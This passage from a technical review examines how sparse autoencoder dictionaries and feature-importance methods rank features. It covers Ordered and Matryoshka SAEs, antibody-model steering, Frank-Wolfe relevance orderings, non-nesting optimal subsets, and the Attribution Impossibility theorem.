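where μ(j) is the position of unit j's match and K the number of units. With four units, swapping the first two gives 0.8. Identical orders give 1 and unrelated ones about 0.

They first tested the method on simulated data in 80 dimensions. Each example is a sum of 5 out of 100 true directions, and the direction at position j occurs with a frequency proportional to j^(−1.2). The table compares the learned dictionaries with the true one:

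| SAE | Order agreement | Average cosine | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain TopK | 0.016 | 0.479 | 0.0257 |
| Matryoshka, fixed prefixes | 0.119 | 0.502 | 0.0339 |
| Matryoshka, random prefixes | 0.054 | 0.480 | 0.0309 |
| Ordered | 0.734 | 0.814 | 0.0073 |

The plain SAE's poor score in the last column suggests that its training went badly, since the true dictionary reconstructs these data exactly and a well-trained plain SAE should have almost no error. Some of the Ordered SAE's lead may therefore come from a better training schedule, which included unit sweeping. The result also surprised Wang and colleagues, who ran a second simulation with 32 directions in 16 dimensions. When the directions occurred about equally often, the Ordered, plain TopK and Matryoshka SAEs all recovered them with an average cosine of about 0.9. The Ordered SAE still had the best order, with an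 agreement of about 0.5, but its reconstruction error was higher.

Results on Gemma-2-2B were mixed. With 4,096 units, the order agreement between Ordered SAEs from different random starts was close to 0.8. Fixed Matryoshka SAEs had almost no agreement within their first group of 128 units, as expected, and about 0.5 over longer prefixes. But the directions agreed less, on average, in Ordered SAEs than in either Matryoshka version. Compared with the random-prefix version, Ordered SAEs had more reproducible directions near the front of the dictionary and less reproducible ones further back, with the crossover somewhere between 1,024 and 2,048 units. On Pythia-70m the crossover came much earlier, at about 128.

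The late units in Ordered SAEs probably get too little training, as they do in nested dropout. Wang and colleagues trained Ordered SAEs from the same starting weights on two different collections of text, and the order agreement was nearly 1. They suspect this is because the late units had hardly moved from their starting weights. They did not use unit sweeping on real language models, where it might have helped.

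Wang and colleagues also added units from a much larger dictionary to a small one to check how much the small one missed. If an added unit improves the reconstruction, that suggests it carries something new. With BatchTopK, 73.8% of the added units improved the reconstruction, compared with 33.8% with Ordered SAEs.

### Does the loss order features by frequency?

Wang and colleagues support the method with a theorem. It assumes that every example is an exact sum of at most m true directions with non-negative activations, and that the spark of the true dictionary is above 2m. Under these assumptions, any dictionary that minimises the ordered loss consists of the true directions, arranged from most to least frequently active.

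A small example contradicts this. Let m be 1, and take two perpendicular directions. The first is active in 60% of examples with size 0.1, and the second in the other 40% with size 10. All the assumptions hold. With equal weight on the two prefixes, the loss depends on the order as follows:

| First unit | Error with first unit only | Error with both | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent but small | 0.4 × 10² = 40 | 0 | 20 |
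| Less frequent but large | 0.6 × 0.1² = 0.006 | 0 | 0.003 |

The loss strongly prefers to put the less frequent direction first. What it ranks here is the energy of each direction:

energy = share of examples in which it is active × average squared activation in those examples

Ranking directions by energy or by frequency gives the same order when their activations are similar in size. The simulations with 100 directions drew every activation from the same distribution, so the good order agreement in them could not show where the two rankings differ.

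The error is in the last step of the proof. The first step is to argue that a minimiser of the ordered loss must also reconstruct the data perfectly with the full dictionary. By the uniqueness theorem for sparse codes, the minimiser must then contain the true directions in some order. The last step is to conclude that this order must be by frequency, because only that order matches the theorem's numbering of the true directions. But numbering the true directions by frequency does not force the learned ones into the same order. The proof would also have to compare the losses of different orders at shorter prefixes, which it does not do.

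The first step also has a gap. The proof multiplies the matrix of reconstruction errors by the activations of the last unit and assumes that the product is not zero because neither factor is. But the product is zero whenever the last unit already fits the data as well as it can. The claim itself also fails in some cases. Suppose two directions are 30° apart and active in 60% and 40% of examples, always with size 1, and m is again 1. A dictionary with both true directions has an error of at least 0.4 with its first unit alone and none with both, for an average of 0.2. A dictionary that uses a first unit halfway between them for every example has an error of about 0.067 at both lengths, and so the same average. The ordered loss is therefore lower for the dictionary with the halfway unit than for the one with the two true directions, even though the directions have equal sizes.

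In PCA, the best single direction is always part of the best pair, so one solution can be optimal at every length. This is not always true of sparse dictionaries. In the example with a 30° angle, the best single direction is not part of the best pair, just as the lasso's first choice, c, was not. Training with a nested loss then produces a compromise, and the weights on the prefixes determine which lengths are furthest from their optimum. A nested loss does order features by frequency when their directions are perpendicular and their activations are of comparable size, but real SAE dictionaries have overlapping directions and activations of very different sizes.

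### Reconstruction order and rare features

All these methods order units by how much they help to rebuild the activations. As with the activations of single units, this can differ greatly from their effect on what the network does. Consider two perpendicular features in a language model, with made-up numbers:

| | Common feature | Rare feature |
|---|---|---|
| Active on | 1 in 2 tokens | 1 in 1,000 tokens |
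| Activation when active | 1 | 2 |
| Energy | 0.5 | 0.004 |
| Rise in prediction loss if removed, on tokens where it is active | 0.001 | 5 |
| Rise in prediction loss, average over all tokens | 0.0005 | 0.005 |

A nested loss puts the common feature first because it has 125 times the energy of the rare one. Yet the rare feature has ten times the average effect on the model's predictions, and 5,000 times the effect when active. In a Matryoshka SAE, such a feature would probably end up in one of the last groups, so anyone who read only the first group would miss it.

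Wang and colleagues note that rare features contribute so little to the squared error that an SAE can represent them badly without noticeably increasing it. They propose a measure that computes the relative error of each true feature on the examples where it is active, then gives every feature equal weight. In simulations with uneven frequencies, this measure was much better than the ordinary error at predicting whether an SAE had recovered the true features. Computing it requires knowing the true features, so it works only on artificial data. It corrects for frequency and size but does not account for what later layers do with a feature.

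The nested construction could also use a loss other than reconstruction error. A developer could run the network on each partial reconstruction and penalise the change in its output, as end-to-end SAEs do with the full dictionary. The order of the features should then more closely reflect their effect on the output. A feature with a large effect on very few tokens could still come late, because the loss would still be an average over ordinary text.

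### Steering an antibody model

Haque, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* that early units in an Ordered SAE can strongly affect a network's output. They studied p-IgGen, a 17-million-parameter model that generates antibody sequences one amino acid at a time. They tried to make the model favour IGHJ4, the most common of several human genes that can supply one section of an antibody's heavy chain.

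The units of a TopK SAE were easy to interpret. In the final layer, the best one identified IGHJ4 antibodies with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.752, compared with 0.513 for labelling every antibody as IGHJ4. But steering the model with this unit or either of the next two best did not reliably increase the share of IGHJ4 antibodies. Two of the three responded to amino acids that all human genes of this type share, although they were good indicators of IGHJ4 in context.

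For the Ordered SAE, Haque and colleagues looked only at the first 50 units. Unit 12 was positively associated with IGHJ4, and unit 49 negatively. They added each unit's direction to the activations at various strengths and generated 1,000 antibodies each time. The share of antibodies with IGHJ4 rose with the strength of unit 12 (a correlation of 0.943) and fell with that of unit 49 (−0.980). The steered antibodies still looked natural by several measures, but the two units activated throughout the sequence, which made them harder to interpret. Early units in Ordered SAEs also steered two other antibody models towards a different gene, with correlations of 0.872 and 0.986.

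The study does not isolate the effect of the ordering. The TopK dictionary for p-IgGen was four times as large as the ordered one and was trained on 1.8 million sequences instead of 100,000, and either difference could change which features appear. Haque and colleagues report steering with both types of SAE only for p-IgGen. They also did not test whether early units steer better than late ones, as they should if the units are ordered by importance. Unit 49 had as consistent an effect as unit 12, but the correlations do not measure how large the effects were.

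### Attribution-guided distillation

The selection method of Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, which the discussion of SAEs mentioned briefly, combines nested prefixes with a score for effect on the output. After each round of training, it takes the units in the smallest prefix and computes for every token

|activation of unit j × (g · dⱼ)|

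where g is the gradient of the next-token loss with respect to the network's activations and dⱼ is the unit's direction. A unit's overall score is the 99th percentile of these values over a sample of tokens. The method sorts the units by score and keeps the smallest set that makes up 90% of the total. These units form the core of the next round, which includes them in every prefix.

Martin-Linares and Ling ran seven such rounds on Gemma-2-2B, starting from a published Matryoshka SAE. The 197 units that survived the last two selections became the final core. To check that this core was useful, they trained another SAE with a random core of the same size. During training, the random core fell almost entirely out of use, while the selected core remained in use. SAEs with the selected core had less absorption than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs and did better on some other tests, but their units were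 much harder to describe automatically at the sparsest settings. Of the sparsity levels they tried for the selection, only 160 and 320 active units per token led to cores that stayed substantially the same from round to round.

Taking the 99th percentile effectively removes rare features from the ranking. If a unit is active on fewer than 1% of tokens, more than 99% of its values are zero, so its score is too. The rare feature in the table above would score zero however much the model depended on it, while the common one would get a positive score. Martin-Linares and Ling chose a high percentile to favour units with repeated large effects and limit the influence of single outliers. An average would count rare features to some extent, but a few extreme tokens could decide the ranking. Martin-Linares and Ling also note that ablating each unit would measure its importance more directly than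 the gradient does, but would take more computation.

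## Ranking features after training, and the limits of any ranking

Nested training orders the features in a dictionary while the dictionary is being learned. Researchers can also rank the inputs of a network that has already been trained. *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* (Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta, 2021) does this for single predictions of image classifiers. It uses the same measure of error to find a small set of relevant pixels and to rank all the pixels.

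### Relevance maps and relevance orderings

Take an image that a classifier labels "monkey". Keep some of its pixels, replace the rest with random noise, and see how much the score for "monkey" changes. If it hardly changes, the pixels that remain were enough for the prediction. To put this in symbols, give each input i a relevance score sᵢ between 0 (replace it) and 1 (keep it). The distortion is

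D(s) = average of (Φ(x) − Φ(s × x + (1 − s) × n))²

where Φ is the network's score for the class it predicted, x is the image, n is the noise, and the multiplications apply to each input separately.

A sparse relevance map minimises D(s) under a budget:

s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ ≤ k

An older version of the method added an L1 penalty to the distortion instead of setting a budget, so users had to adjust the penalty's weight, λ, until the map had the size they wanted. The budget limits the sum of the scores, not the number of non-zero ones, so a map with a budget of 100 can cover more than 100 pixels if some have partial scores.

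The Frank-Wolfe algorithm finds the map in small steps. Each step identifies the k pixels where raising the score would reduce the distortion fastest, then moves the map part of the way towards one that keeps only those pixels. The map stays within the budget throughout. The algorithm finds only a local minimum, so a better map may exist.

A relevance ordering has to work for every budget at once. It minimises

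(1/(n − 1)) × Σₖ (distortion when only the first k inputs in the order are kept)

where k runs from 1 to n − 1. Like nested dropout, this averages the error over the places where someone might cut the list.

There are far too many orders to try them all, so Macdonald and colleagues relax the problem. They write an order as a table with a row for each input, a column for each position, and a single 1 in every row and column. They then allow fractions, as long as each row and column still adds up to 1, so an input can be half in first place and half in third. For a handwritten digit from MNIST, with 784 pixels, the table has about 615,000 entries. A colour photograph with 150,528 inputs would need about 23 billion. For photographs, they computed separate maps for 15 budgets instead of running the ordering method, and averaged the maps so that inputs appearing in many of them come early in the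 order.

To compare the results, they kept a growing share of the inputs from the top of each list and measured the distortion. On 50 MNIST images, a map made for one budget did well at that budget but worse at others. The average of several maps came close to the best single map at every budget. The ordering method did best overall. All of these methods beat established ones such as LIME and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. On photographs, the averaged maps beat the older penalty version at every budget.

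The ordering method's success is unsurprising because the test measures almost exactly what the method minimises. The result shows that the optimisation works, but another measure of importance could give a different order.

### Best sets that do not nest

In these experiments, a larger budget mostly added pixels to those a smaller one had already selected. For the monkey, the maps started with parts of the face and body, then added more of the body and the tail. Sets that grow this way form a ranking, but nothing guarantees that the best sets will do so.

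Consider a network that computes

Φ = 2a + 3bc

from three inputs that are each −1 or 1. The prediction to explain has a = b = c = 1, so Φ = 5. Replacing an input means drawing it again by a fair coin flip.

| Inputs kept | Distortion |
|---|---|
| None | 38 |
| Only a | 18 |
| Only b, or only c | 38 |
| a and b, or a and c | 18 |
| b and c | 8 |
| All three | 0 |

The best single input is a, but the best pair is b and c. Keeping b without c does not help, because the sign of the product bc remains random. The best pair therefore excludes the best single input, so no ranking can put a first and also have b and c as its top two.

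An order that starts with a has a distortion of 18 with either one or two inputs, so its average is 18. An order that starts with b and c has distortions of 38 and 8, for an average of 23. The ordering objective therefore puts a first, although the first two inputs then can't be the best pair, b and c. Choosing a separate set for each budget gives an average of 13, which no ranking can match. Averaging the two best sets doesn't produce a ranking either, because each input appears in one of them and all three get a score of ½.

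In the earlier lasso example, the best sets failed to nest because the features were correlated. Here the inputs are independent, and the best sets fail to nest because b and c interact. Procedures that add one feature at a time, such as forward stepwise regression, can miss the best set in both cases because they never drop a feature they have chosen. *Submodularity in Statistics* (2015) points out that a feature's contribution to the fit can change completely depending on which others are present. In this example, adding c to b lowers the distortion by 30, but adding c to a does not lower it at all.

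The best subset of features need not contain the best single feature, even when the features are independent of each other within each class. Toussaint (1971) gave a counterexample in *Note on optimal selection of independent binary-valued features for pattern recognition*. Cover (1974) published a related note, *The Best Two Independent Measurements Are Not the Two Best*.

The most general result is by Cover and Van Campenhout (1977), in *On the Possible Orderings in the Measurement Selection Problem*. Suppose all the subsets of some measurements are ranked from worst to best, in any order where adding a measurement never makes a subset worse. They show that some two-class problem with normally distributed measurements has error rates in exactly that order. So the performance of small sets need not indicate which larger set is best. They conclude that no known step-by-step selection procedure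 is sure to find the best set of k measurements unless it examines every set of that size. With 30 inputs, there are already about 155 million sets of 15.

### Are interpretable neurons the important ones?

People who study a network often begin with the features they can understand, but these are not always the important ones.

An early test suggested that neurons that are easy to interpret are no more important than confusing ones. *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, 2018) describes experiments at DeepMind on networks that classify images. Some neurons were easy to interpret because they responded to only one class, such as cats, while others responded to seemingly unrelated images. The researchers deleted neurons and measured the loss of accuracy. They found little relationship between how selective a neuron was and how much accuracy fell when it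 was deleted.

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, trained small networks on images of digits, clothing and everyday objects, ranked the neurons by selectivity, and deleted more and more of them from one end of the ranking. They deleted neurons in groups because these networks are so redundant that losing a single neuron often makes no difference. Selectivity was a poor guide to importance across a whole network, but within any one layer of a ReLU network, the more selective neurons tended to matter more.

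Both results can hold at once. Suppose two neurons in an early layer have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and deleting them lowers accuracy by 3 and 4 points, respectively. Two neurons in a late layer have selectivities of 0.6 and 0.7, and deleting them lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. Within each layer, the more selective neuron matters more, but across both layers, the two least selective neurons matter most. This pattern is called Simpson's paradox. It can arise in real networks because selectivity generally rises towards the later layers, where Amjad and colleagues also suspect there is more redundancy.

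A neuron's rank also depends on how damage is measured, so the same neuron can rank low for overall accuracy and high for a single class. Amjad and colleagues describe follow-up work on AlexNet in which deleting selective neurons had little effect on overall accuracy but a large effect on single classes. Deleting the ten neurons in one layer that were most informative about a class lowered detection of that class by more than 40% on average.

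Selectivity for a class is only one test of interpretability. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim applied a different test to single weights and found that those with larger effects were easier to explain.

### Are simple features the important ones?

Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, asked a similar question about simplicity. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and extracted 10,000 features, each a direction in the layer just before the decision layer. To measure how complex a feature z is, they tried to predict its value from the activations of each earlier layer with a linear model. With n layers,

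complexity of z = 1 − (1/n) × Σ (information about z that a linear model can extract from layer ℓ)

Suppose a network has four layers and a score of 1 means perfect prediction. A colour feature with scores of 0.8, 0.9, 1 and 1 has a complexity of about 0.08, while a whisker feature with scores of 0, 0, 0.2 and 1 has a complexity of 0.7. In the real network, the simplest features included detectors for sky, grass and straight lines, and the most complex included detectors for whiskers and insect legs.

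They measured importance by how much a feature adds to or subtracts from a class's score:

importance of z = average of |z × (slope of the class score with respect to z)|

The decision layer is linear, so for each image this product is exactly how much the score would change if z became zero.

After the first pass through the training data, there was no clear relationship between a feature's complexity and its importance. By the end of training, 90 passes in, more complex features tended to be less important. This is a tendency among thousands of features in one network, so sorting features by simplicity would give only a rough idea of their importance.

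Fel and colleagues also measured the complexity of the most important 1% of features throughout training. The average complexity of all the features rose quickly and then levelled off, but that of the top 1% fell. They compare this to sediment, because the network seems to move the computation of its most important features into earlier layers. However, they extracted a new set of features after every pass, so the top 1% at the end may not be the same features as at the start. Simple features may have become important, instead of important features becoming simple. They also acknowledge that their measure can overstate complexity early in training, because it assumes that each layer makes features as easy as possible for a linear model to read.

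### Models that disagree about the order

The limits so far apply to a single network. If someone trains the network again, the new one may be equally accurate but rely on its features in a different order. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that this limits every method of ranking. They consider all the models that a training procedure could produce, and write φⱼ(f) for the importance of feature j in model f, by whatever measure the user prefers. They would like a ranking to be:

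- **faithful**, so that it puts j above k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f)
- **stable**, so that it is the same for every model f
- **complete**, so that it decides the order of every pair of features.

Suppose that two of the models disagree about j and k:

φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f), but φₖ(f′) > φⱼ(f′)

Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. When it holds, no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, say j. A stable ranking must then also put j first for f′, where k is more important, so it is unfaithful to f′. If the ranking puts k first, it is unfaithful to f for the same reason. Caraker and colleagues also verified the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

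Under these exact definitions, faithfulness and stability conflict even without completeness, because faithfulness to f requires j above k and faithfulness to f′ requires k above j. Dropping completeness resolves the conflict only if faithfulness has a weaker meaning, that a ranking never contradicts the model but may leave a pair tied. The proof also works for that meaning, and a ranking can then be both faithful and stable by leaving j and k tied.

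### When do models disagree?

The theorem is relevant only where its assumption holds. Caraker and colleagues show that it holds when two features, j and k, are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them would leave the distribution of the data unchanged. If a network relies more on j, swapping the first-layer weights of j and k produces a network that has the same expected error but relies more on k. If the training procedure treats the two features alike, either one is equally likely to rank higher.

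They list zero correlation as a way to escape this, but the argument does not depend on correlation. Suppose y = a + b plus noise, with a and b independent. One sample of data might give estimated effects of 1.02 and 0.98, and the next might give 0.98 and 1.02. Correlation does make the problem much worse. With n examples, noise of variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the difference between the two least-squares estimates has a variance of

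2σ² / (n(1 − ρ))

At ρ = 0.98 this is 50 times as large as at ρ = 0, so features with clearly different effects can also swap ranks.

How often two features swap places in the ranking depends on the average gap in their importance relative to how much that gap varies from model to model. If the gap is twice its standard deviation, about 2% of models reverse the order, assuming a normal distribution. If it is half the standard deviation, about 31% do. In a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of cell size with a correlation of 0.98 had a reversal rate of 48%. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but different importance, had a rate of 2%. In loan data from Lending Club, no correlated pair was unstable.

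It is less clear how different two effects must be for their order to be stable. Caraker and colleagues found reversals 48% of the time in one experiment and none in another, though both had a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2 between the effects.

### How far apart the importances can be

Caraker and colleagues also calculate how unequally a single model can treat two interchangeable features. For the lasso, they say the ratio of the two features' importances is infinite at any correlation above zero. They reason that the lasso keeps exactly one feature from each correlated group, so the others have an importance of 0.

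When the lasso keeps only one of two correlated features, the ratio of their coefficients is infinite, but it often keeps both. Let y = a + b, with a correlation of 0.9 between a and b. With unlimited data and λ = 0.19, the lasso gives each feature a coefficient of 0.9, so the ratio is 1. An infinite ratio is therefore possible for correlated features, but not guaranteed. Checking the proof in Lean does not change this, because the proof assumes that the lasso keeps only one feature.

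Boosted trees are sequences of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. For these models, the predicted ratio is 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the two features. The feature that the first tree uses takes most of the signal the two share, and later trees fit what remains. At a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives about 5.3, but the measured ratios were between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. In random forests, which train their trees separately, the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows.

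### How common is the problem?

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets and ranked the features by their average absolute SHAP values. They called a dataset unstable if at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 changed order in more than 10% of the models. By this standard, 52 of the datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more.

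A dataset counts toward the 68% if it has even one unstable pair, and datasets with many features have many pairs, so the figure does not mean that most rankings are mostly unreliable. Both features in the unstable pair may also hardly matter. The survey looked only at correlated pairs, so it cannot show how often uncorrelated features change places.

Neural networks may be less stable than boosted trees. On the breast cancer data, 87% of all pairs were unstable across 20 small neural networks, compared with 37% for boosted trees, or 23% when every model was tested on the same patients. SHAP values for neural networks are estimates, which adds some noise. But repeating the estimates for one fixed network made only 11% of the pairs unstable, so most of the disagreement came from differences between the networks.

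Such reversals can affect people who receive an explanation. In a simulation of loan decisions with five correlated kinds of income, 43% of 6,602 rejected applicants got a different main reason for the rejection depending on which of 25 models supplied it.

### Averaging models and accepting ties

The remedy that Caraker and colleagues propose is to train M models from different random starts, average each feature's importance over them, and report a tie wherever the order is unclear. For each pair they compute

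Z = |average difference in importance| / (standard deviation of the difference / √M)

and treat the pair as tied if Z is below 1.96. On artificial data with groups of correlated features, averaging 25 models reduced the reversal rate within groups from 16–19% to 3–4%.

The two measurements of cell size had average importances of 0.940 and 0.901, a gap of only about 0.15 standard deviations. With 25 models, Z would typically be around 0.15 × 5 = 0.75, so the method would report a tie. By their formula, it would take about 120 models to get the order right 95% of the time. They report that reversals disappeared with 50 models, but they had trained only 50, so they apparently had just one such average to check. By the same formula, the order would still be reversed about 14% of the time with 50 models.

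A tie therefore means that too few models have been trained to determine the order of the two features. Training enough additional models would settle it unless the features are exactly equal. But training M models takes M times as much compute as training one, which is manageable for boosted trees on a table of patient data but usually impractical for a large language model.

Averaging also makes the ranking describe a feature's typical importance across the models that training might have produced, though any one of those models may rely on the features in a different order. A scientist who wants to know which measurements help to predict cancer will probably prefer the average, since the random start of one training run doesn't matter to them.

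### Ranking one fixed model

Someone debugging a network already in use needs the ranking for that network, even if another training run would have produced a different one. A ranking of one fixed model can be faithful and complete, and the theorem doesn't rule it out because it gives up stability. Caraker and colleagues accept this, and note that a fixed procedure with a fixed random start gives the same ranking every time. When they switched off the random sampling in their boosted trees, the rankings from all 50 models agreed. When they trained each model on a different 80% of the data, 45 pairs of features became unstable.

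The other limits remain even for a single, fixed model. The network that computes 2a + 3bc has no randomness in its weights, yet its best single input, a, is not part of its best pair, b and c.
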